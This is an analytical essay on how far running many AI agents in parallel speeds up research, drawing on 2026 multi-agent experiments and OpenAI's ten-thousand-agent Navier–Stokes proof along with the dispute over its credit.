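Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, writes that even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as smart as Einstein, the copies' biases would be highly correlated. People face a milder version of this problem. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. Einstein helped found quantum theory but never accepted that nature is fundamentally random, a view Bohr defended. A hundred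 Einsteins might all have looked for a way to avoid that conclusion.

Duplicated research is also worth less than duplicated goods, because a second copy of the same discovery adds nothing, while a second identical car is still useful to somebody. Trammell nevertheless expects the lack of variety to be temporary. Developers can alter a neural network far more easily than anyone can alter a brain, so further training could eventually make groups of AI systems more varied than groups of people. Their weights would then differ, so they would no longer strictly be copies.

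### Many short attempts or one long one

An operator with 64,000 tokens to use can run sixteen attempts of 4,000 tokens each or one attempt of 64,000. The short attempts can run at the same time, and each starts from scratch, so a bad assumption in one does not affect the others. But none of them can use what another has worked out, and none can solve a problem whose solution takes more than 4,000 tokens to write.

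That limit often matters. On the physics problems that Yang used, models with a limit of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens reached an answer in only 12–65% of attempts, depending on the model. With 16,000 tokens, they did so in 82–93%. Yang also selected problems on which, at the 4,000-token limit, reward-trained models had outscored the models they were trained from, 68% to 44%. With 64,000 tokens and no extra copies, the models without reward training scored 80% on these problems, so the longer limit helped at least as much as the training had.

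Long attempts can also waste tokens. When Tang and colleagues doubled the length limit on a model's answers during training, the answers became nearly twice as long but barely any better. The model used more tokens even on easy problems that it already solved every time.

The main advantage of a long attempt is that later steps can build on earlier ones. In the table above, a model that gets each step right 30% of the time needs about 130 billion independent attempts at a twenty-step problem. If a verifier could check every step, the model could repeat each one until it was right, which would take three or four tries per step on average, or about 67 in all. Twenty copies could all try the same step at once and share a correct result, which would give them a 98% chance of finishing in twenty rounds. Even this small amount of communication helps more than adding billions of isolated copies,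 and teams of agents communicate much more.

Few real problems have a verifier for every step, so a model that reasons at length has to detect its own mistakes, and a single missed one can make everything after it wrong. Many short attempts are therefore better when the solution is short and easy to check, and long attempts are better when it needs many steps that depend on one another.

### Problems that are inherently serial

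Twenty rounds is the minimum in that example because each step needs the result of the one before. For some problems, adding copies cannot avoid this kind of waiting.

A clear example is a task built on a scrambling function from cryptography, which turns any number into another that looks random. The task is to scramble a number, scramble the result, and continue a million times. Extra copies could help only by guessing an intermediate result and starting from there. There are about $10^{77}$ possible results, so a billion copies that each made a billion guesses would have a chance of roughly one in $10^{59}$ of guessing the next result. If the function is perfectly random and a solver can only feed it numbers and see what comes out, one can prove that the task takes a million steps, one after another, unless such a guess succeeds.

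A more general result concerns problems called P-complete, such as working out the output of an electronic circuit in which each component has to wait for the components that feed it. If some method let a reasonable number of processors solve all of these problems in very few rounds, the same would be possible for every problem an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time. Most computer scientists think no such method exists.

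A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it has to write something down. It can do many more by writing out intermediate results and reading them back. A thousand copies that each write a short answer do a thousand times as much calculation as one copy, but no more steps in sequence.

Some problems that look serial can be split among many copies. One copy adding a thousand numbers by keeping a running total needs 999 steps, each depending on the last, but 500 copies could add the numbers in pairs, then add those results in pairs, and finish in ten rounds. A problem that seems to need a long chain of reasoning may have a similar shortcut that nobody has noticed, and finding it could be a good use for many copies.

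When a chain of reasoning has no shortcut, only generating its tokens faster will finish it sooner, no matter how many copies of the model are running. A chain a million tokens long takes more than five hours at GPT-6 Astra's standard speed and would take 22 minutes at GPT-5.6 Sol's fastest.

Experiments can also be serial. Trammell points out that training an AI model involves many calculations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company train more models at the same time, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes each training run finish sooner. The company also can't avoid the wait by testing every possible model at once. Even if each weight could take only two values, a model with 10 trillion weights would have $2^{10\text{ trillion}}$ possible versions, and a device that stored them all using today's technology would be too big for light to cross in the age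 of the universe.

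## Teams of up to a thousand agents on one task

Unlike copies that work in isolation, as in repeated sampling, agents that communicate can build on one another's results. They can divide a job, check each other's work and merge it into a single product, but they also have to read messages and resolve conflicts. Several recent experiments keep the model fixed and vary the number of agents, which separates the effect of adding agents from the effect of using a better model.

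### Rebuilding pandoc

The largest of these experiments ran up to 1,024 agents on one programming task, about a tenth as many as OpenAI used for the Navier–Stokes proof. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) took its tasks from ProgramBench, which gives agents a finished program that they can run but whose code they cannot read. The agents have six hours, without internet access, to write one that behaves the same way, and hidden tests then score the new program. *Agensh* used the five programs, out of 200, on which leading models do worst. One of them was pandoc, a document converter whose original version has about 104,000 lines of code. Every agent was a copy of GPT-5.6 Sol.

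| Agents | Tests passed, average of five programs | Tests passed, pandoc only |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 19.31% | 33.89% |
| 8 | 20.68% | |
| 32 | 26.52% | |
| 128 | 28.78% | 50.94% |
| 1,024 | | 55.06% |

On pandoc, each of the seven doublings from 1 agent to 128 added about 2.4 percentage points on average, and each of the next three added about 1.4. Staggered launches may explain part of this decline. To keep agents from all claiming the same work at the start, the researchers launched one every 30 seconds in the first hour and one every 3 seconds after that, so the last of the 1,024 started about an hour and three quarters after the first. The average across the five programs also rose unevenly, by about half a point per doubling up to 8 agents, almost 3 points from 8 to 32, and just over 1 point from 32 to 128.

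The team of 128 worked about 700 agent-hours and the team of 1,024 about 4,800, by a rough count from the launch schedule. The last 4 points on pandoc therefore took about 1,000 agent-hours each.

Larger teams also made progress sooner. On pandoc, 128 agents were passing more than 30% of the tests after half an hour, 32 agents after an hour, and eight agents after an hour and a half. A single agent was still below 30% after two hours. It eventually exceeded that level with at most six hours of work, less than the 8 to 12 agent-hours that the team of eight needed.

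### Dividing, checking and merging

Nobody manages an Agensh team. Each agent looks at what the others have done, claims a piece of work on a shared notice board and writes the code. It then compares its results with the original program's, merges its code into the common version and starts again. The notice board also lists facts that agents have established and approaches that failed, so that others don't repeat the work. All the agents receive the same instructions, except that each has its own number.

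The agents still took on different jobs. Eight agents rebuilding gromacs, a program that simulates molecules, agreed on how its parts should connect and then wrote the parts separately. In a team of 32 working on the programming language PHP, several agents approved a contribution, then withdrew their approval when another agent found a case where it failed. The contribution's author fixed the fault. Agents in teams of 128 chose reviewers who had worked on similar code before, and in the team of 1,024 several agents specialised in merging other agents' work.

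Genewein and colleagues observed that specialisation among copies often amounts to giving them different instructions. These copies had the same instructions but came to behave differently because of what each had read and done. Zhan and colleagues found these habits by reading the agents' records, but did not measure how much any habit raised the score.

Communication takes more work as a team grows. Nine agents form 36 pairs that might need to talk, and 1,024 agents form more than 520,000. A notice board replaces most of these conversations, but every agent then has to read it. Agensh limits most notes to 100 characters, or around 25 tokens. Ten notes of that length from each of 1,024 agents would total about 256,000 tokens, close to the 272,000 that one of these agents can take in at once. The system therefore shows at most the latest 2,000 notes and lets agents search the rest.

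Merging is partly serial work. If two agents change the same code, the second to submit has to combine both versions, test the result and resubmit it. Zhan and colleagues told all agents to stop adding features and merge their existing work 45 minutes before the end of the six-hour run, so an eighth of the time went mainly to finishing work already started.

Agents also duplicate each other's work, perhaps because copies share the same weights and see the same situation. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents in an earlier system that built the same feature from the same starting code and got the same score. They overlapped again on the next feature, although one had posted a note claiming it.

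Their own system adds an agent, the Advisor, which reads a summary of all results and gives each worker a specific experiment to run. The Advisor can apparently prevent a lot of waste, though it used less than 0.6% of the tokens. When Zhang and colleagues stopped passing on its assignments partway through a run, the team's further progress fell by between 10% and 84%, depending on the task and the timing.

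Too much sharing can make agents think alike. In *AREAL-RSI*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents speed up programs for graphics chips. In all seven comparisons, agents that shared findings and had different research roles produced faster programs than agents working separately, cutting running time by 1.9–27.5%. They also beat agents that shared findings without separate roles, by 1.3–33.9%. The two ranges imply that sharing alone did worse than no sharing in at least one comparison. The system passes an unsolved problem to at most one other agent, so that the whole team does not pursue the same doubtful explanation.

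Larger teams were also less efficient in an experiment with physical equipment. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave each agent its own two-armed robot and had teams work out how the robots could push a T-shaped block into position. Eight agents succeeded in about two hours and one agent in about five, so the team used about 16 robot-hours instead of 5. On a second task, putting pins into holes, token use also rose faster than team size. In larger teams, the agents spent more of their time summarising each other's work and less operating the robots.

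If research speed is proportional to $N^\lambda$, where $N$ is the number of agents and $\lambda$ is the parallelisation exponent, then a 2.5-fold speed-up from eight agents gives a $\lambda$ of about 0.44. This estimate comes from one task and two rounded times, so the second decimal place is unreliable.

### Giving one agent the same amount of computing

A team of nine agents usually writes far more tokens than one agent, and extra tokens improve results even without teamwork. An experiment can isolate the effect of teamwork only if the single agent gets as much compute as the team.

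In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 120 billion weights to work in organisations. One copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight other copies as specialists. Training rewarded all the agents equally for the team's result, and a time limit encouraged them to work in parallel. On a benchmark of advanced olympiad proofs, the trained model scored 23.8% alone and 39.0% with eight specialists. The organisation did better than the single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, with an average gain of 3.6 points.

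Most of this gain came from the extra tokens. When a single agent could think for as many tokens as the organisation, it achieved about four fifths of the gain across 12 benchmarks. Eight agents that worked separately, with a final step to select the best answer, reached similar average scores. The researchers calculated that the organisation took about a third as long as the single agent and just over half as long as the separate agents.

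We cannot tell from an average how much of the 15-point gain on proofs a single agent would have recovered. The comparison may also favour the organisation, because the researchers trained this model for teamwork.

That training seems to matter a great deal. Two other models, Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small, each scored lower in the same organisation than alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. During Avalon's training, the share of runs in which agents reviewed each other's work rose from 40% to 67%. The share of opening plans that divided the building work by component fell from 71% to 36%, and by the end about half the plans set up separate stages for building, testing and reviewing. Such training is an example of what Trammell calls parallelisation technology, meaning tools and methods that let more researchers work usefully at once.

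Avalon's organisations brought no improvement on coding benchmarks. The pandoc result may differ because pandoc has many features that agents can rebuild separately, while a typical coding benchmark task requires one repair or one short program.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) directly tested how the effect of using a team depends on the type of task. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents that never communicate, agents that report to a coordinator, agents that debate as equals, and a mixture of the last two. The comparison covered nine models and six sets of tasks, with the tools, instructions and total computing kept the same.

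The largest gain was in financial analysis, where agents could research different sources at the same time. A team with a coordinator succeeded on 63.1% of tasks, against 34.9% for one agent, an improvement of 81%. The largest loss was in a planning task from the game Minecraft, where all four kinds of team did 39–70% worse than one agent. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks in place and crafted the wall. A team with a coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall, though only the crafting was necessary. In fixing bugs in real software, all the teams did slightly worse than one agent.

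Coordination added 58% to 515% to the single agent's computing workload, and the mixed design added the most. Errors spread further in teams without a coordinator, where failures between agents multiplied wasted work about 17 times, compared with about 4 times in teams with one. The effect on final results was much smaller, with teams' overall error rates only 1.1 to 1.3 times those of single agents.

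Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks. Their statistical model explains little more than a third of the variation in scores, so this threshold is approximate, and the threshold may differ for newer AI models. The statistical model is better at choosing between designs, and picked the best one in 87% of the cases held back for testing.

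These losses do not show that a team is less capable than one of its members. Because the total number of steps was fixed, each member of a team had fewer than the single agent, and a job that needed a long run of steps could fail for that reason alone. An operator with cheap computing could give every member as many steps as the single agent had and leave most of them idle.

### A formula for agents and time

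An operator with a fixed budget has to choose between a few agents working for a long time and many working briefly. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off on 30 past machine-learning competitions, scoring each result by the percentage of the leaderboard it would have beaten. Each agent has its own chip for running experiments. A coordinating program stores all the solutions and gives each agent that becomes free either a good one to improve or two to combine. In one competition on the properties of molecules, a strong solution reached gold-medal level after an agent combined it with the data preparation from a much weaker one.

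The researchers fitted their results with the formula

$$P(N,t) = 100\cdot\frac{g}{g+1}, \qquad g = \alpha\,\log(\gamma t+1)\,\log(\beta N+1),$$

where $P$ is the score, $N$ the number of agents and $t$ the time in hours. With Google's Gemini 3.0 as the model, the best fit was $\alpha = 0.973$, $\gamma = 2.631$ and $\beta = 4.854$. The published scores fit if the logarithms are to base 10. For one agent working for 24 hours, $g$ is about 1.35 and the predicted score is 57, close to the measured 56.8. For eight agents over the same time, $g$ is about 2.81 and the predicted score is 74, compared with a measured 71.8.

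The logarithms grow slowly and the score cannot exceed 100, so doubling the agents or the hours adds less each time. Extra agents also add less when there is plenty of time. Eight agents led one agent by 18.6 points after 3 hours, but by only 12.5 after 72. For a fixed budget of $C$ chip-hours, the product of the two logarithms is largest when $\gamma t$ equals $\beta N$, which gives

$$N^* = \sqrt{\gamma C/\beta}.$$

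With 24 chip-hours, the best choice is four agents for six hours. With 2,400 chip-hours, the best choice is 36 agents for about 67 hours, so a larger budget is best spent on both more agents and more time.

Eight agents working for 3 hours scored 59.9, while one agent working for 24 hours scored 56.8, even though splitting a fixed amount of work among more workers normally wastes some of it. The gap widened to 7.5 points at 144 chip-hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues think that a wide range of early solutions keeps the search from settling on a mediocre one. The advantage also depended on the agents sharing their solutions, because eight agents that started every attempt from scratch improved quickly but then levelled off at about the single agent's score.

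According to the formula, one agent would need about 93 days to match what eight agents do in 24 hours, which is nearly twelve times as much total agent time. That estimate extrapolates far beyond the measurements. The formula also can't show whether the single agent would ever catch up, because the researchers chose a form in which unlimited time or unlimited agents always gives a perfect score. Taken literally, it implies that enough agents could reach a perfect score in one minute, although training a single model for these competitions can take hours.

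Switching to a better model saved about as much time as adding seven agents. With eight agents, Gemini 3.1 scored 71.7 after 3 hours, about the same as Gemini 3.0 after 24 hours.

### Fresh starts

How well one agent does with more time depends on what it keeps from earlier attempts. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent, four separate agents and a communicating team of four, each setup with the same total budget. The four separate agents beat the single agent on three of four tasks, for example by 21% on average in a programming contest. They did no better on the fourth task, improving a script that trains a small language model in five minutes.

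As their records of past attempts grew longer, all the agents slowed down, made smaller changes and reasoned less about each one. In another task, the agents had to write a program that ran in as few clock cycles as possible on a simulated chip. Agents working alone handed in no new program in 532 of 763 turns, and nearly always ended such a turn by saying that no further progress was possible. One of them called 1,710 cycles the practical limit but later reached 1,644, and a team eventually reached 1,077.

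The remedy was to delete everything except the best solution so far and start again with fresh agents. A team that did this three times had the best results on all four tasks, including the one where separate agents had gained nothing. Fresh starts also helped single agents. After one stalled in the programming contest, 30 more attempts with its old records improved its score by 1.6%, while 30 attempts from a fresh start improved it by 4.5% at about half the cost.

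This resembles Vinge's fast mind that turns into a tape loop, except that the agents stalled within hours and their successors did better without most of the notes. Some apparent limits on one agent are therefore limits on one long session. A stalled team gained 9.2% from its fresh start, but it also spent more than four times as much as the single agent. Tan and colleagues did not give a single forgetful agent the team's whole budget, so their results don't show how much the team itself added.

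Zhang and colleagues come closest to the missing comparison, partly because they used the same chip-programming task. In their system, every worker starts each attempt with an empty memory and receives only its assignment, its best program and brief feedback. They varied the number of workers but kept total tokens fixed at a billion for the chip program and 700 million for each of four large software projects.

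| Workers | Chip program, cycles (fewer is better) | Hours | Software projects, average score | Average hours |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1,109 | 98.1 | 41.2 | 62.1 |
| 3 | 1,112 | 39.0 | 50.4 | 22.6 |
| 7 | 1,113 | 18.3 | 44.5 | 14.4 |
| 15 | 1,107 | 14.8 | 46.1 | 8.5 |

On the chip program, one worker did as well as fifteen. The four results lie within 6 cycles of each other, less than the normal variation between runs. Fifteen workers finished 6.6 times as fast as one, which corresponds to a parallelisation exponent of about 0.7. After a quarter of the tokens, the teams of seven and fifteen were far behind the single worker, so a shorter experiment would have made the larger teams look worse.

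Nearly all of the apparent advantage of teams on the software projects comes from one project, rewriting the tools for the programming language Dart. On that project, one worker scored 14.8, three scored 45.2 and seven scored 18.1. Without it, the averages range from 49 to 53, and fifteen workers do slightly worse than one. Most of these figures come from a single run, so the Dart result may be luck.

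### What one agent could do with more time

None of these experiments shows that a team solved something one agent could not have solved with the same amount of work and a good way of managing its notes. The chip program is the clearest case of teams being only faster. On Avalon's benchmarks, extra thinking by one agent made up for most of the difference. The machine-learning competitions are the best evidence that teams are more capable, since eight agents did better than one for the same chip-hours and the gap was still growing. But that advantage seems to have come from keeping several different solutions under development, which one agent could also do by working on each in turn.

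If the task can wait, one copy with good notes could do every member's work in turn, so these teams extend what the AI can do in practice but not in principle.

A single agent would need about 200 days to work the 4,800 hours that 1,024 agents together spent on pandoc. The highest speed OpenAI has announced for GPT-5.6 Sol is 14 times the standard speed, which might cut this to about two weeks if all the time went to generating tokens. Zhan and colleagues ran single agents for at most six hours. Even then, the agents tended to stop early and had to be prompted to look for more to do. Left to itself for 200 days, a single agent would probably have stalled, as the agents in Tan and colleagues' experiment did.

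The largest team also failed 45% of pandoc's tests. If each further doubling of the team added 1.4 percentage points, passing them all would take more than 30 doublings, or trillions of agents. Long before that, it would be cheaper to extend the deadline or wait for a better model.

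## Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

The largest team in those controlled experiments had 1,024 agents. In September 2026, OpenAI used about ten thousand to solve a famous mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air move. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that the equations always have solutions in a generalised sense. But nobody knew whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

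### How the run worked

OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August. Four days later, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They decided to try the new model on all the open problems and a few other important questions.

The researchers divided the agents into groups of different sizes. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their own group. For Navier–Stokes, the researchers gave some groups the versions of the problem in which flows always stay smooth and others the versions in which blowup can happen, so nobody had to guess in advance which was true.

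The researchers also set some easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that blowup can happen even when no outside force acts on the fluid. This surprised the researchers, who then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. When further training produced a better version of the model partway through the run, they switched the agents to it.

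People also controlled how the groups shared ideas. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful findings from each group and pass them on. In the smaller experiments, too, agents often did best when they kept several lines of work separate and shared findings selectively.

The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and received findings from other groups. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and verifying it.

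### What the agents proved

Charles Fefferman's official description of the problem for the Clay Institute lists four statements, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution. Under statements A and B, a fluid with no outside force on it always stays smooth, either in unlimited space (A) or in a space that repeats like wallpaper (B). Under statements C and D, a smooth flow can break down in those two settings, possibly with a smooth outside force acting on it.

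OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves C and D. For every positive viscosity, there is a smooth force that drives a fluid from rest to unlimited speed at time 1, while the fluid's total kinetic energy stays below a fixed bound. The force acts only within a limited region and for a limited time.

Any flow of an incompressible fluid satisfies the equations if we define the force as whatever would produce that flow. The hard part is to find a flow whose speed grows without limit while the force stays smooth. The agents' answer is a vortex in which fluid spirals inward and escapes upwards and downwards along the axis. If $\tau$ is the time left before the blowup, the vortex's core changes roughly as follows:

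$$\text{width} \sim \tau^{1/2}, \qquad \text{height} \sim \tau^{1/2-h}, \qquad \text{speed} \sim \tau^{-1/2-h},$$

where $h$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. The core's volume is proportional to its width squared times its height, and its kinetic energy to its volume times its speed squared, which gives $\tau^{1/2-3h}$. The energy in the core therefore shrinks to zero even as the speed grows without limit.

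This flow alone would need an infinite force in a ring around the core, where the vortex joins the slower fluid outside. The proof therefore adds waves there. A tiny outside force starts each wave, and the vortex amplifies the wave until viscosity damps it. The waves carry momentum, and their average effect cancels the part of the force that would have become infinite. The proof uses finer and finer waves as the blowup approaches, and further corrections remove the remaining errors.

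The result is narrower than it may sound because it relies on an external force. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) notes that most people use "the Navier–Stokes problem" to mean the version without a force. A and C can both be true, because the flow in C needs that force. The Clay Institute nevertheless said on 11 September that the problem "has apparently been settled", though OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

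The version without a force remained unsolved for about ten weeks longer. On 20 November, the mathematician Terence Tao reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had proved, with heavy use of AI, that blowup can happen without a force. Their proof also has a Lean version.

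Mathematicians have since worked through OpenAI's proof by hand. Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University began with a readable account of it, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026), in which they called the work "a major advance" and claimed no original mathematics. In late November they published a shorter proof of the same result, *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026). They also cite a theorem by Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol that, under certain conditions, rules out blowup in a shrinking core of this general type if the force is analytic. Analyticity is stricter than smoothness, because an analytic force's values in any small region determine its values everywhere.

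### The size of the run

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do 880,000 hours of work. That is about 100 years without a break, or as much as 44 mathematicians working 2,000 hours a year would do in a decade. The true figure is lower, because some agents joined partway through. If most of them moved to Navier–Stokes after the Euler result, and that result took the first 50 hours, they worked on Navier–Stokes for at most 38 hours each, or about 43 years without a break in total.

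OpenAI counts about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems, including about 130 billion for Navier–Stokes. The 10,000 agents on that problem therefore averaged 13 million tokens each, which is 41 tokens per second over 88 hours, or 95 over 38 hours. GPT-6 Astra writes about 54 per second in its ordinary mode, so the agents probably ran at close to normal speed, and the run was so large because there were so many of them.

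The agents working on Navier–Stokes also sent 2.7 million messages, or about 270 each. They wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message sent, so evidently far more of their output went into their own work than into talking to each other. An agent can hardly have read every message. Even at 100 tokens per message, that would have meant reading 270 million tokens, about twenty times as many as the average agent wrote.

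Willison (2026) calculates in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at Astra's list price. The Navier–Stokes share of those tokens would cost $6.5 million. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The finished proof is 166 pages long, so the agents wrote almost 800 million tokens per page.

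A single agent writing 41 tokens per second would need a century to produce as much. At 750 tokens per second, the fastest speed OpenAI has announced for GPT-5.6 Sol, it would still need five and a half years. Using thousands of copies extended what the model could do in practice, because nobody would have waited a century for the answer.

### What the number of agents contributed

OpenAI changed too many things at once for anyone to say how much the ten thousand agents mattered. The model was new and, according to the company, significantly more capable than Astra, and it improved during the run. The agents could start from the Euler result. People chose which problem should get the most agents and which findings to pass on. OpenAI did not try the problem with a single agent, and a fair comparison would be slow, because even a hundred agents would need a year to do 880,000 hours of work.

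Much smaller teams have also produced important results. The Euler proof took about 5,000 agent-hours, roughly 1% of the work spent on Navier–Stokes. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe an even smaller effort at Anthropic in August 2026, when an employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on one line.

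Claude did not prove it, but it did prove that more than 66% of the zeros lie on the line, when the best previous result was about 42%. It came up with more than 600 initial ideas, coordinated about sixty other agents and wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics. That is about 4,000 times fewer than the Navier–Stokes run used, and would cost about $1,550 at Astra's list price. (In November, Alpöge used an internal AI model to prove a more general form of the whole hypothesis, as Tao reported.)

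These results suggest that the individual model's ability mattered a great deal. They do not show that a hundred agents would have been enough for Navier–Stokes. The Navier–Stokes equations include viscosity, which tends to smooth out a flow, so a proof for the Euler equations does not directly carry over.

If the proof depended on a rare idea, having ten thousand agents made it more likely that at least one would think of it. The agents could also do separate calculations at the same time, if the proof needed many. The vortex, the waves and the later corrections are closely linked, even though they look like jobs for different agents. The vortex must have a shape that lets the waves supply exactly the missing momentum, so an agent working on either one needed to know about the other. Zarov and colleagues remark of this run that having many agents work at once does not guarantee that they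 collaborate well.

The best test would be to give the same model a problem about as hard as the Euler one, fix the total number of tokens, and compare teams of one, ten and a hundred agents. At 41 tokens per second, one agent could do the Euler team's 5,000 hours of work in seven months, or in a few weeks with a faster version of the model.

### How new the ideas were

The AI systems built on earlier work by mathematicians. Quanta Magazine traces both OpenAI's proof and the work of Alpöge and Buckmaster to a strategy that Diego Córdoba, a mathematician in Madrid, developed with his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Since 2013, most people working on blowup had simulated a promising flow on a computer and then proved that the errors in the simulation were too small to matter. In his 2021 dissertation, Martínez-Zoroa pioneered a method that didn't need a computer.

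In *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, Tao (2026) explains the strategy in general terms. Let $N(u)$ stand for the force that a flow $u$ requires. Suppose that $u_{lo}$ is a flow that varies only on large scales and needs a force $f_{lo}$. Mathematicians then add a correction $u_{hi}$ that varies on much finer scales, which changes the required force:

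$$N(u_{lo}+u_{hi}) = f_{lo}+f_{hi}.$$

If the correction makes the flow much more violent but needs only a tiny extra force $f_{hi}$, they can start again from the result and add a still finer correction. After infinitely many rounds, the flow blows up. By 2023, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had made this work for a version of the Euler equations, but the total force wasn't smooth, and the Clay problem requires a smooth force.

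Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, spent about a year trying to close this gap as a personal project, with help from Claude and Codex. After months of slow progress, they succeeded in August for the Euler equations and a related system. They had a Lean-checked proof by 22 August, two weeks before OpenAI's agents finished. Buckmaster called the AI's first version of the proof the most horrendous he had ever read.

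The pair announced their results the night before OpenAI published its own. Tao wrote that night that their breakthrough made solving Navier–Stokes look "very feasible" in the near future, so the agents solved a problem that specialists already considered nearly within reach. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story were Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. But Córdoba told Scientific American that he and his colleague were "a little bit in shock" (*OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*), so the last step was apparently not obvious even to them.

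People disagree about how closely OpenAI's proof follows that strategy. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's method was similar to Alpöge and Buckmaster's, while OpenAI says the proofs differ significantly. OpenAI's paper does not mention Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa in its survey of earlier work.

In both OpenAI's proof and the approach of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, a large-scale flow amplifies finer waves, in an endless series of smaller and smaller scales. But in a separate post, Tao (2026) explained that in Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach, the fine waves have hardly any effect on the larger flow. OpenAI's proof depends on that effect, because the waves have to push back on the vortex to keep the outside force smooth. In this respect the proof is closer to convex integration, an older technique that Buckmaster and other mathematicians had already used on fluid equations. OpenAI's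 paper cites that work.

OpenAI's proof therefore looks like a combination of known techniques with some new ideas that connect them. Lei and Ren say they kept two of OpenAI's ideas in their simplified version. One is a way to adjust the vortex in one place without disturbing it elsewhere, by making five integrals cancel. The other is a set of conditions under which two families of waves can together supply the missing momentum. Both seem to be real contributions, but much smaller ones than the new concept of gravity that a model would have to find in the 1911 test.

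Tao had earlier doubted how well AI systems understand the mathematics they produce. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, he compares the AI behind some solutions to Paul Erdős's problems to a clever student who has memorised everything for the test without understanding it deeply. He also considers solving a problem "only a proxy goal" for understanding it. By that measure, some of the value of the Navier–Stokes result came later, when people such as Lei and Ren explained it.

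The November proof without a force also took an unsurprising approach. Tao described it as following one of the expected paths, building an approximate solution numerically and then proving that an exact one lies nearby. This closely resembles the computer-based approach that most specialists had been using before Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa tried a different one.

### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster says OpenAI started work on the problem only after it heard of the pair's progress. According to Axios's *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, he also raised the possibility that drafts the pair had put into Codex had helped OpenAI's model, and alleged that Bubeck had pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge works for a competitor.

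OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort and that the pair were first to solve the Euler problem with a force. It says neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before they released it. At first the company said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Gusev and Bernal Neira write that OpenAI later said an investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts. Bubeck denies trying to take credit away from Alpöge and has apologised for one remark, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

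Even if OpenAI's account is entirely right, the rumour may have helped. A company is more willing to spend millions of dollars on a problem when it has reason to think AI can solve it. Willison (2026) quotes Tao's worry that a mere rumour can now set off a massive AI effort before the original researchers can finish. Tao fears that mathematicians will respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves. That would leave future AI systems with less published work to build on, and Navier–Stokes shows how much they can gain from it.

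### About 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each

In its next large release, OpenAI spread its effort over many problems instead of one. On 6 October 2026, it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It solved or made progress on 372 of them, or about 9%.

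This is better evidence that the model can do new mathematics without people steering it along the way than the Navier–Stokes run is. It doesn't quite test one copy working alone, because a single prompt can start a long run with many agents. The 9% also depends on which problems OpenAI chose.

Problems in a batch like this can be attempted in parallel, so twice as many copies can attempt twice as many problems in the same time. It is less clear how much extra copies would help with the other 91%. As with repeated sampling, some of those problems might be solved after ten more attempts and others never.

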